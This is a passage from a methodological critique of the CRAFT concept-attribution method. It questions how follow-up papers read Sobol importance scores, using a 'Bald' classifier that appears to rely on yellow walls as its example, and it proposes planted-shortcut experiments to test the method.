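Other studies apply CRAFT's scores without checking the finding. *Cluster Paths* (2025) applies CRAFT to a classifier of facial attributes. For the class "Bald", the top concepts reflected yellow walls and dark backgrounds. Taken at face value, this means the classifier relies on the background to recognize baldness, which would be a serious fault. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation. The researchers used 512 designs, 16 times as many as Fel and colleagues used in their comparison of estimators, which cuts the standard error to about a quarter.

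There are other explanations, though. A Sobol index has no sign, so a yellow wall may count against "Bald". The dictionary may also reflect the photographs more than what the classifier learned. When Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a ResNet50 with random weights, the concepts for "chain saw" were based mainly on colors. They consider the sanity check passed because a trained network gives very different concepts. By the same reasoning, it is a cause for caution when the top concepts are background colors. Putting the same bald heads in front of different backgrounds would show whether the classifier's answer depends on the wall.

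*Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) uses CRAFT to study how pruning, the removal of some of a network's weights, affects its concepts. The paper describes concepts with low importance as background or unused features. The "Bald" example shows why that reading may be wrong. Comparing two networks is also difficult because each has its own dictionary. A parachute's canopy could lose importance after pruning just because NMF now divides it between two vectors.

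Researchers often choose Sobol indices because of the deletion test in the CRAFT paper. Bhusal and colleagues, for example, cite this test as their reason for preferring Sobol indices to TCAV. The test is relevant to choosing between the two scores, but it doesn't confirm any particular discovery about a classifier.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) uses a stronger check, although it doesn't factorize activations. The researchers planted five misleading sounds in the training data and first confirmed that the classifiers had learned four of them as shortcuts. Their method clearly identified three of the four, but for the fourth, wind, it found a vague "continuous sound". It raised no false alarms for classifiers that had not learned a shortcut.

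The same design would work for CRAFT. Researchers could train one classifier on photographs in which bald people usually stand in front of yellow walls, and another on photographs in which the walls vary. They could change the backgrounds to confirm that only the first classifier relies on the walls, then check whether CRAFT ranks the wall concept high for the first and low for the second.
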